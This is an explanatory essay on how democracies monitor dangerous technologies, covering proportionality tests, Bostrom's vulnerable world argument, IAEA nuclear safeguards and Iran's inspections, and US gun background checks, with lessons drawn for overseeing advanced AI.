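# How democracies monitor dangerous technologies, and what this teaches about overseeing advanced AI

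## What a monitoring regime is and how to judge one

Democratic states leave most activities alone until somebody breaks the law, but they monitor a few before that happens because misuse could kill many people or finance serious crime. They count nuclear material, check people who buy guns, make banks report their customers and send inspectors into chemical plants. A monitoring regime is the set of rules, records, checks and penalties a state uses to watch such an activity. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree over how far the state should control the most capable AI systems and what such control would do to a free society.

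In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI far smarter than humans would wipe humanity out. They want a worldwide ban on the research that leads to it. Under the heading *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, the book's online supplement argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. It adds that a ban would not have to reach far into ordinary lives, because a leading AI model today requires an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The supplement also argues that the bar for state intervention should stay high, and that the ban should bind governments as well as companies.

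Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, takes a different lesson from history. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (March 2026), he hopes that Americans have learned from the PATRIOT Act, the 2001 statute that widened surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, and from the 2013 leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor, which revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Barak is writing about governments that use AI to spy on citizens, and he does not discuss limits on AI companies. He argues that past autocracies needed a large, obedient staff to watch the population. In East Germany, one percent of the people were informants, in addition to the full-time secret police. AI agents that never leak and never refuse an order could replace that staff.

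The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The supplement describes a state that watches a few companies and their chips, while Barak describes one that watches everybody. The worry that connects them is that the first kind of monitoring could drift into the second. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act to catch terrorists, and the government then read one section of it as authority to collect the phone records of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. Whether a regime drifts in this way depends a good deal on its design.

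### The instruments

Most regimes combine some of six instruments. A licence is prior permission for an activity that is otherwise illegal, and the state can attach conditions to it or take it back. A registry is a central list of who owns a controlled item. It lets officials trace the item later, but doesn't stop anyone by itself. A customer check, which banks call know-your-customer or KYC, requires a firm to establish who a customer is before serving them. A reporting requirement is a duty to tell the state about certain events, either every event above a fixed size or those that look criminal (a suspicious activity report). In an inspection, officials visit a site to compare the records with what is there. A prohibition bans the activity outright, and usually needs at least one of the other five to detect breaches.

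Officials monitor directly through licences and inspections. They can also require private firms to check customers and file reports, and a firm may have to report a customer without telling him.

Monitoring is easiest at a chokepoint, a scarce input or narrow step that every dangerous use must pass through. For example, some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which people can use to make methamphetamine. US law requires pharmacies to keep these medicines behind the counter, check the buyer's identity and log the sale, so the police do not have to watch every place where someone might make the drug. A threshold is the quantity or value above which a duty to register, report or submit to inspection begins. Pharmacies do not have to log the sale of a single packet with no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, about two tablets. This exemption is convenient for people with a cold,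 but it also encourages structuring, which means splitting an activity into pieces that each fall below the threshold.

A chokepoint works only until people find a way around it. Large methamphetamine producers in Mexico switched to a recipe that doesn't use pseudoephedrine, so pharmacy logs can't detect them. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book concedes that AI monitoring has the same weakness, because meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. The supplement treats this as a reason to act early, but it is equally a reason to doubt that an AI regime built around chips would stay as unobtrusive as it could be today.

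### Proportionality, and the American alternative

Courts in Europe and in many countries elsewhere use a four-step test to judge whether an intrusion is proportionate. A measure must pass every step. The pharmacy log can serve as an example.

1. The measure must serve a legitimate aim. Keeping methamphetamine off the streets is one; finding out which politicians take which medicines is not.
2. It must be suited to the aim. If the people who make the drug no longer buy cold medicine, the log fails here.
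3. It must go no further than needed. If smaller packets would work just as well without anybody writing down names, the log is unnecessary.
4. It must cost less than it gains. A log that stopped one small laboratory a year might still not justify a permanent record of what millions of sick people bought.

A British case shows that the third step has real force even when judges defer to the government on the size of a threat. After September 11, Parliament gave the government power to detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if it suspected them of terrorism. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state depart from the right to liberty in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (Macdonald, 2009) recounts how the House of Lords, then the highest British court, reviewed the power in 2004. Most of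 the judges accepted that an emergency existed, several with open doubts, because they thought the matter largely one of political judgment. But the government did not lock up British citizens without trial when it suspected them of the same thing. Detaining the foreigners could therefore hardly be necessary, and eight of the nine judges ruled against the government.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so American courts instead begin by asking whether there was a search at all. If there was, they ask whether it was reasonable, which usually means that the police needed a warrant specific enough to prevent an open-ended search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court answered only the first question. Police looking for the robber of a Virginia credit union had a warrant that made Google hand over location data, at first without names,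 for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. After two rounds of narrowing, Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The justices held by six to three that this was a search. They left the lower courts to decide whether it was lawful, as Fritze (2026) reported in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*.

American courts first ask whether a measure is a search. If it isn't, the Fourth Amendment doesn't require the government to justify it, however many people it affects. Under the third-party doctrine, obtaining records that customers have handed to a company often doesn't count as a search. A European court would normally still ask whether the measure is necessary and how heavily it burdens people. American courts also don't generally require the government to use the least intrusive means. The same regime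 can therefore be lawful in one system and unlawful in the other, so a designer who copies a foreign model should check which legal test it had to pass.

### The argument for watching everyone

Legal tests of this kind assume that society can absorb the occasional failure. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest general case for monitoring by asking what happens if society cannot. He begins with the fact that an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are luckily very hard to produce. He then imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery.

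Bostrom argues that secrecy would fail because physicists elsewhere would discover the method themselves, and that removing the ingredients would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Deterrence would fail too, because a few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy a city even if they died doing it. He finds it plausible that this group makes up more than one person in a million. The remaining option is to catch them while they prepare, which requires the state to watch everybody closely enough to see the preparations begin.

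Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited capacity to prevent crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade.

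He also imagines one way of leaving that condition. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the feed in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, less than one percent of world output.

Bostrom does not recommend building it. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, help majorities impose their views, and make people too guarded to say anything unusual, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody has grounds to be confident that it is false. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the premises, objecting that few people want to cause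 a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not a given. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the argument requires only a handful of such people if each can do enough damage.

Bostrom's case for watching everyone assumes that the ingredients of the threat, such as glass and a battery, are already everywhere. For biological threats he proposes much narrower measures: background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and a small number of closely monitored firms that make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. His argument supports guarding a chokepoint where one exists, and universal surveillance only where none exists or the last one has gone.

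### Whose liberty, whose safety

Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This prediction is a clear example of what worries the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about the habit of "balancing" liberty against security. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), he warns that this way of talking draws people in with easy cases, such as everybody taking off their shoes at the airport so that everybody flies more safely. The same reasoning is then used to justify spying, mass detention and imprisonment without trial.

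Waldron distinguishes giving up some of one's own liberty for one's own safety from taking some people's liberty for the safety of others. A driver who must wear a seatbelt loses a little freedom and becomes safer. Airport checks are similar, since every passenger goes through them and every passenger benefits. But when an airline removes Muslim men from a flight because their praying beforehand frightened another passenger, the men lose liberty and the others gain the security, if there is any. Sometimes the people who lose liberty lose safety too. In July 2005 London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, because they mistook him for a terrorist. Waldron thinks rights exist to limit what a majority may demand of a few people for its own benefit, so they cannot simply be weighed against everything else. He does not claim that every right must stay the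 same however great the danger. In *Eight fallacies about liberty and security*, Luban (2014) argues more bluntly that exchanging someone else's rights for one's own security is not a trade-off at all.

The lawyers Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend balancing security against liberty. As Macdonald reports their thesis, a competent government has already used nearly every measure that improves one without reducing the other. It has reached a frontier where more of one means less of the other, so when an attack makes people value security more, it should accept less liberty in return for more security. Macdonald doubts that governments are anywhere near this frontier. Some nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and officials did not inspect 95 percent of them; inspecting more would not have reduced anyone's liberty. His example in the other direction is the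 British detention case, where freeing the foreigners gave up no security that the government had thought worth detaining its own citizens for. Meisels (2005), in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, rejects the image of balance. She argues that people enter a social contract in order to be safe and that personal safety is a precondition of liberty, so the two cannot be weighed against each other.

None of these replies fully answers Waldron. A frontier shows total liberty and total security but not who has them, and a favourable total is little help to a man in a cell. Waldron's distinction between the total and its distribution also matters in designing a regime. A pharmacy log places the same requirement on every buyer, whereas a watch list singles people out, and its errors fall on particular people. Macdonald notes that in anti-terrorism cases these people are likely to come from ethnic minorities.

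### Six questions

Neither argument settles whether a particular regime is worth having. That takes facts about the regime, and six questions bring most of them out.

1. What does the regime watch? Kilograms of a chemical reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life. A phone's location reveals a good deal, and a record of that kind is useful for many purposes besides the one for which the state collected it.

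2. Who holds the data? Records that stay with a company until a court orders their release are harder to abuse than a central government database. The protection is incomplete, because governments can also buy commercial data, a practice that Barak calls laundering surveillance.

3. What triggers a closer look? It may be a threshold, a random draw, a clerk's unease or evidence against a named person. In *Chatrie* it was presence near a credit union, and Fritze quotes the warning of Chatrie's lawyers that police could as easily draw the line around a church, a political rally or a gun shop.

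4. How often does it detect misuse? This is hard to measure, since a regime that catches nobody may be deterring everyone or missing everyone. Coverage on paper is a poor guide. In the American container programme that Macdonald describes, officials had accepted the applications of 5,000 companies and had actually checked 597 of them.

5. What does it cost the innocent? A false alarm is an innocent person or transaction that the system flags, and when real offenders are rare, false alarms swamp the true ones. Take one would-be mass murderer per million people, the bottom of Bostrom's range. In a world of eight billion that makes 8,000. A system that caught them all and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would raise eight million false alarms, a thousand for every plotter. To get down to a hundred, it could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in ten thousand.

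6. Who checks the watchers? Courts, legislatures and independent auditors can do it, provided that they learn what happened. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, points out that outsiders can often deal with the danger only in retrospect, that the executive's control over state secrets can block even this, and that partisanship can spoil the review once the facts are out. Barak makes a related observation about the NSA: without Snowden, the public might never have heard of its overreach.

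## Counting nuclear material

An atomic bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU), and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily enough for a bomb. A country needs an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges to raise that share. Uranium counts as HEU when the share reaches 20 percent, though weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Separating it, called reprocessing, requires a heavily shielded chemical plant.

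These metals, known as fissile material, are therefore a nearly ideal chokepoint. Officials can weigh them and measure their radiation, and nobody can copy them. Governments also keep weapon designs secret, but nobody can build a weapon from a stolen design without the material. This protection depends on the material staying scarce. According to an older study quoted in the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *Findings on Plutonium*, wider availability of plutonium and HEU would shorten the path to a weapon and make inspections much less reassuring.

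Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. The IAEA uses accounting, seals, cameras and inspections, together called safeguards, to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and covered over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes a body with a similar role for AI.

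### From declaration to inspection

A state first declares its nuclear plants and the material in them. It must send the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a plant. An older rule let it wait until about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. With early drawings, inspectors can plan where to measure and can look at the pipes before concrete covers them.

The operator then keeps books, much as a bank does. It records everything that enters or leaves each part of the plant, and about once a year it measures what is actually there. The material balance compares the two:

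MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount of nuclear material a plant should hold minus the amount its operator finds. Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including measured waste. It should then hold 600 kg. If the operator finds 560 kg, the MUF is 40 kg.

A shortfall like this can occur without theft, because powder sticks to pipes and every instrument is slightly off. The US government has declared about six tons of material from its Cold War weapons production unaccounted for, most of it presumably stuck in pipes, filters and machines or wrongly logged. A plant can also divert material and still show a MUF of zero. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways to hide a diversion, such as overstating what went to waste, borrowing material from another plant during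 an inspection, or replacing real fuel with dummies.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) put tamper-evident seals on containers that should stay closed, and cameras where material might move. As long as the seals are intact and the cameras have run without a gap, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge, and inspectors don't have to measure everything again. To check a plant's records during an inspection, they count items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. The agency also matches each plant's recorded shipments with the receipts at the other end, so anyone falsifying an entry at one plant would need an accomplice at the other.

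The agency's threshold for how much missing material matters is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which someone could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in the low-enriched uranium that most power plants use. The agency also sets deadlines for detecting a loss, called timeliness goals, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts if it had prepared everything else in advance.

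| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU as oxide or another compound | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

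The first row doesn't fit the agency's own principle, cited in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's safeguards for achieving timely detection*, that the time to detection should roughly match the time to conversion. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish the parts in ten days, and inspectors could meet their goal yet arrive almost three weeks after that.

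### How much plutonium could go missing

Accounting works worst at the largest plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If the annual balance at a plant of that size has a standard deviation of 1 percent of throughput, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even if nobody steals anything, normally distributed measurement errors will then push the MUF more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year in three.

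1. Inspectors must decide how large a MUF should start an investigation. If they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, which is 132 kg.
2. Suppose that somebody removes exactly 132 kg. Measurement error is as likely to shrink the MUF as to enlarge it, so inspectors would get an alarm only half the time.
3. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. That makes 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg, which is enough for 33 bombs.

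If somebody took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance when nothing is missing. To detect that loss with 95 percent probability, the operator would have to reduce the standard deviation from 80 kg to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of throughput.

More frequent balances help somewhat. If the operator drew up a balance every month with an error of 1 percent of that month's throughput, the standard deviation would be 6.7 kg and inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of 22 kg. But a 5 percent false-alarm rate every month gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A thief could also avoid detection by taking a little each month. And some errors persist from month to month. A scale that reads too high in January probably still does in December, so its error won't average out over twelve balances.

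Specialists have known for decades that somebody could remove many bombs' worth of material from a fuel plant before the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed. Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* traces the problem to a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study with the same finding. The project, at the University of Texas, campaigns against the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, but its calculations don't depend on that position. The criticism applies to plants where the material flows as powder, liquid or gas. At an ordinary power station, the fuel comes in solid assemblies that inspectors can count.

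At a large plant the balance can't rule out a loss of 100 kg of plutonium, but the plutonium would still have to leave the building, and cameras, seals and radiation detectors can cover the exits. In 2005, operators of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking for months and had spilled a solution containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. The operators had been slow to notice the loss, but all of the plutonium was still on the floor of a sealed concrete cell, so the physical barrier had worked. However, cameras and barriers cover only the exits that inspectors know about.

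### What Iraq hid

Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had not been entitled to enter on routine visits. When one team caught up with trucks carrying the equipment away, Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

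The agency had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct but had done little to check whether it was complete. In 1993 it began a programme to close this gap, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state can accept in addition to its ordinary safeguards. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, the factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment from years earlier. The state can ask for managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

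When a state has accepted the protocol as well as an ordinary agreement, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use, rather than reporting only on the material the state has declared. The protocol also makes the regime more intrusive, extending it to engineering firms and laboratories that never handle uranium. States remain free to refuse the protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to do so.

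### Iran since June 2025

Arms Control Today's *Beyond Access* (2026) argues that the real test of safeguards comes when inspectors can't reach a site, equipment stops transmitting or records stop arriving. In Iran, monitoring began to decline before the bombing. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in February 2021. Since then, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so the agency can't say how many centrifuges there are. Inspectors could still count the declared uranium, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that they were in Iranian facilities almost daily.

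On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for not cooperating over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In November the agency announced that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). But on 20 November the board adopted another resolution, and Iran cancelled the agreement on how inspections would resume the same day. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

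Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and again in September, although the attacks of June 2025 left 13 of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities untouched. Inspectors have never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where it is. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors were due the next day, when the war began.

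The unaccounted-for uranium is a bigger problem than the missed inspections. On 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. This stock contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or roughly ten significant quantities, and most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. Inspectors can no longer verify it or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance area to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the more highly enriched uranium, but inspectors could not go there to check. They also no longer have an opening figure for the next material balance. If they return, they will have to measure everything again, and any shortfall could be due to bombing, an accounting error or theft.

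Libnanews points out that none of this proves Iran has diverted anything. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it cannot conclude that there has been no diversion. In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) supported the referral and said the 60 percent stockpile could not be justified on civilian grounds.

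Iran replies that it cannot admit inspectors while it is under threat. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued in late November that the agency can't demand inspections while refusing to condemn attacks on the sites, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), from the partisan Iranian outlet ABNA24, adds a concern that inspection data could help the attackers choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

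The Western position is legally stronger, because the agreement has no clause that lets a state suspend inspections when another state attacks it. But the four governments' answer doesn't address Iran's objection, which concerns safety and motive. Both rounds of attacks followed critical findings by the agency. That doesn't show that inspectors supplied targets, and the agency has promised to protect confidential information. Still, any government that watched these events may conclude that a declared site is easier to bomb than a secret one.

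### Licences and vetting at home

The IAEA checks governments. Each country's own police and regulators deal with theft by employees or gangs, and they have powers that no international body has.

In the United States, a private company may hold plutonium or enriched uranium only under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or a state that has an agreement with it. The licence limits how much the company may hold and sets conditions for guarding and counting it. The regulator can inspect the company, and can fine it or shut it down if it breaks these terms. The strictest rules begin at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU). These thresholds are far below the IAEA's significant quantities, which is sensible because thieves might combine material stolen from several places.

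The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), created by a 1957 treaty, goes further and owns the fissile material, though companies in its member states may use and consume what they have lawfully acquired for civil purposes. Euratom's inspectors have access at all times to every place and record, and to every person whose job involves the material. If a company refuses, the European Commission can seek an order from the president of the EU's highest court. The Commission can also withdraw a company's material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside management on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel manufacturer in Germany that had broken the accounting rules, and the court upheld the decision. As Hiroshima for Peace notes, EU countries accept these inspections in addition to the IAEA's.

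Companies trade and burn publicly owned fuel much as if it were theirs, and the United States had a similar ownership rule until 1964. Oversight relies mostly on the powers of inspection and seizure. Public ownership mainly makes it harder for a company to treat a seizure as an attack on its property.

These measures fail if the thief is an employee with the keys, so regulators also require checks on staff. Before anyone may enter the protected parts of an American nuclear power plant without an escort, the company must verify their identity and past jobs, check their credit history, send their fingerprints to the FBI and have a psychologist assess them. Workers then face random, unannounced drug and alcohol tests, and the number of tests each year must equal at least half the number of people in the programme. A worker loses access for at least 14 days after a first failed drug test and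 for five years after a second. Under a rule known as behavioural observation, workers must report colleagues who seem impaired or untrustworthy, and they must report their own arrests. The Department of Energy applies a stricter programme, with yearly medical and psychological reviews, to people who handle nuclear weapons or large amounts of weapons material.

Few people outside the armed forces and the intelligence services accept this much scrutiny at work, but American courts have allowed it. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld random urine tests at a Nebraska nuclear plant, partly because people in dangerous and closely regulated work can expect less privacy. By Waldron's distinction, this scrutiny is also easier to defend than a watch list, because it applies to everybody who takes the job and they know about it beforehand. The burden is heaviest for people with an old conviction,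 debts or a mental illness. Workers who fear losing their access may also hide a mental illness, which the programme is meant to find.

Vetting has failed in serious ways. In August 2014 somebody inside the Doel nuclear power station in Belgium deliberately drained the oil from a turbine, wrecking the turbine and keeping the reactor off the grid for months. Investigators never identified the culprit. They learned that a former contractor who had passed the security checks and worked at Doel until 2012 had gone to fight for jihadists in Syria, but they did not link him to the sabotage. Operators responded by adding cameras and barring anyone from entering certain areas alone, which helps guard against dangerous people who pass the checks.

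The licensing of radioactive sources has been weaker still. Hospitals, builders and oil companies use these sources in machines and gauges. Someone could scatter them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb", though they can't produce a nuclear explosion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing system with fake companies. In 2007 its investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence within weeks. In a second round of tests, reported in 2016, regulators rejected two fake companies and licensed a third. In 2022 the GAO reported that two suppliers had accepted forged licences and shipped material, which the investigators sent back.

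In these cases, officials had checked the documents but not whether the business was real. When they insisted on visiting the premises first, the deception usually failed. The GAO also urged the NRC to make suppliers confirm licences with the regulator for smaller sources, as they already had to for the most dangerous ones. Because there have been few tests and investigators chose the points of attack, the results don't show how often real criminals succeed. But the tests cost little and exposed faults that no audit of the paperwork would have found. Few other monitoring regimes use such tests.

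### An unequal regime and its record

Iran's complaint of double standards has a basis in the rules. The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. They may keep their weapons, and they choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. The IAEA then picks from that list, and a state may withdraw material from inspection if it follows the terms of its agreement. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's conclusions there cover only the items under safeguards. Iran, which joined the treaty and has no known nuclear weapons, is supposed to account for all its nuclear material.

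Under current safeguards, counting civilian fuel in a country that may legally build bombs would accomplish little, but that doesn't justify the underlying bargain. In the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers also undertook to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear arsenals. Inspection between equals is possible. Hiroshima for Peace describes how Argentina and Brazil, which both once had suspicious nuclear programmes, inspect each other through a joint agency.

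The best argument for the regime is how few countries have the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, after which IAEA inspectors checked its nuclear material accounts. Safeguards aren't the only reason so few countries have the bomb, because many that could have built one didn't want to or had an American promise of protection.

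No state is known to have made a bomb from declared material while inspectors were still counting it. Iraq hid its weapons program from them. North Korea submitted a declaration in 1992, and the agency's samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It expelled the inspectors in 2002, then left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had a clear warning from safeguards more than a decade before the test and failed to use it.

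The treaty's terms made such an exit possible. US State Department officials warned in the 1960s that a member could stockpile weapons-usable fuel, call it peaceful and come within weeks of an arsenal (Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard, 2004, *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*). A perfect count would not prevent this, because the stockpile is legal until the state decides to use it for weapons. The only remedies are to limit who may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, which adds another inequality between states, or to respond quickly once inspectors lose access.

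That response is up to the Security Council, whose five permanent members are the same five nuclear powers. Yeni Şafak reports that when the Council met in October 2026 to hear the IAEA's director general on Iran, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda.

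## Checking people who buy guns

American civilians own roughly 400 million guns, more than one per person, and no federal agency has a list of the owners. Guns last for decades and, unlike plutonium, are spread across millions of homes. The federal government does little to track them from one owner to the next. Its main control is a check on the buyer when a licensed dealer sells a gun.

### A purchase from a licensed dealer

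The customer first fills in Form 4473 from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). He gives his name, address and date of birth and answers questions about anything that would disqualify him. Federal law bars nine groups of people from having guns, including most people with a felony conviction, unlawful drug users and people under certain domestic violence restraining orders. Lying on the form is a crime. The dealer checks the customer's photo ID and then contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) or, in some states, a state agency.

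The FBI searches its files for the buyer and gives one of three answers. "Proceed" means the dealer may hand over the gun, "denied" means he may not, and "delayed" means the FBI has found something it needs to look into, such as an arrest with no recorded outcome. The check usually takes minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. If the FBI hasn't decided after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale, though some large chains refuse to. For buyers under 21, a 2022 law extends the limit to ten business days if a possible juvenile record needs checking.

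In 2021 the FBI and state agencies received about 22.4 million applications and denied 371,000 of them, or 1.7 percent (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2025). Some denials are mistakes, for example when the buyer shares a name with a criminal. The buyer can appeal. Someone who keeps being delayed can also ask the FBI to keep his details on file so that it recognises him next time, but he then gives up the anonymity that the law promises other buyers.

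Denied buyers rarely face prosecution. The GAO found that prosecutors had taken up 12 cases from about 112,000 federal denials in fiscal year 2017. Since 2022 the FBI has had to tell local police about a denial within 24 hours, but in many states the buyer can still look for a private seller who won't run a background check.

### Who keeps which record

The FBI learns who wants to buy a gun but not the serial number. The dealer records both, but only for his own customers.

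| Record | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase form, with the buyer's name and the serial number | Dealer | Until the dealer closes, then the ATF takes it |
| Approved check | FBI | Buyer's identity: 24 hours; dealer's number: up to 90 days; transaction number and date: indefinitely |
| Unresolved check | FBI | Up to 90 days, except the transaction number and date |
| Denied check | FBI | 10 years, then a federal records centre |
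| Report that one buyer bought two or more handguns within five business days | ATF | Buyer's name: two years, unless police trace one of the guns |
| Registration of a machine gun | ATF | Permanently |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets most of the FBI's limits, and a National Archives records schedule covers the dealer's number. The rule for the purchase form dates from 2022. Before that, dealers could destroy forms after 20 years.

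Police can still trace a gun without a central registry. Suppose they find a pistol beside a body.

1. They send the make, model and serial number to the ATF's tracing centre in West Virginia.
2. The ATF asks the manufacturer or importer which wholesaler bought the pistol.
3. The wholesaler names the dealer.
4. The dealer looks up the sale and gives the ATF the first buyer's name.

If the dealer has gone out of business, the ATF searches his old records itself. By late 2021 it held about 920 million records from closed dealers, mostly as scanned images, which its staff cannot search by the buyer's name. A trace ends with the first retail buyer, so the collection works poorly as a registry, though critics say it amounts to one. If the first buyer sold the pistol privately ten years ago, detectives have to ask him who has it now.

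### Why there is no federal registry

Congress built this system in three steps. It first passed the Gun Control Act of 1968, after the murders of President Kennedy, Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. The act required dealers to have a licence and keep records, and it barred several groups from buying guns. President Johnson had also wanted a national gun registry, but Congress refused. Under the act, dealers mostly had to take the buyer's word that he was eligible.

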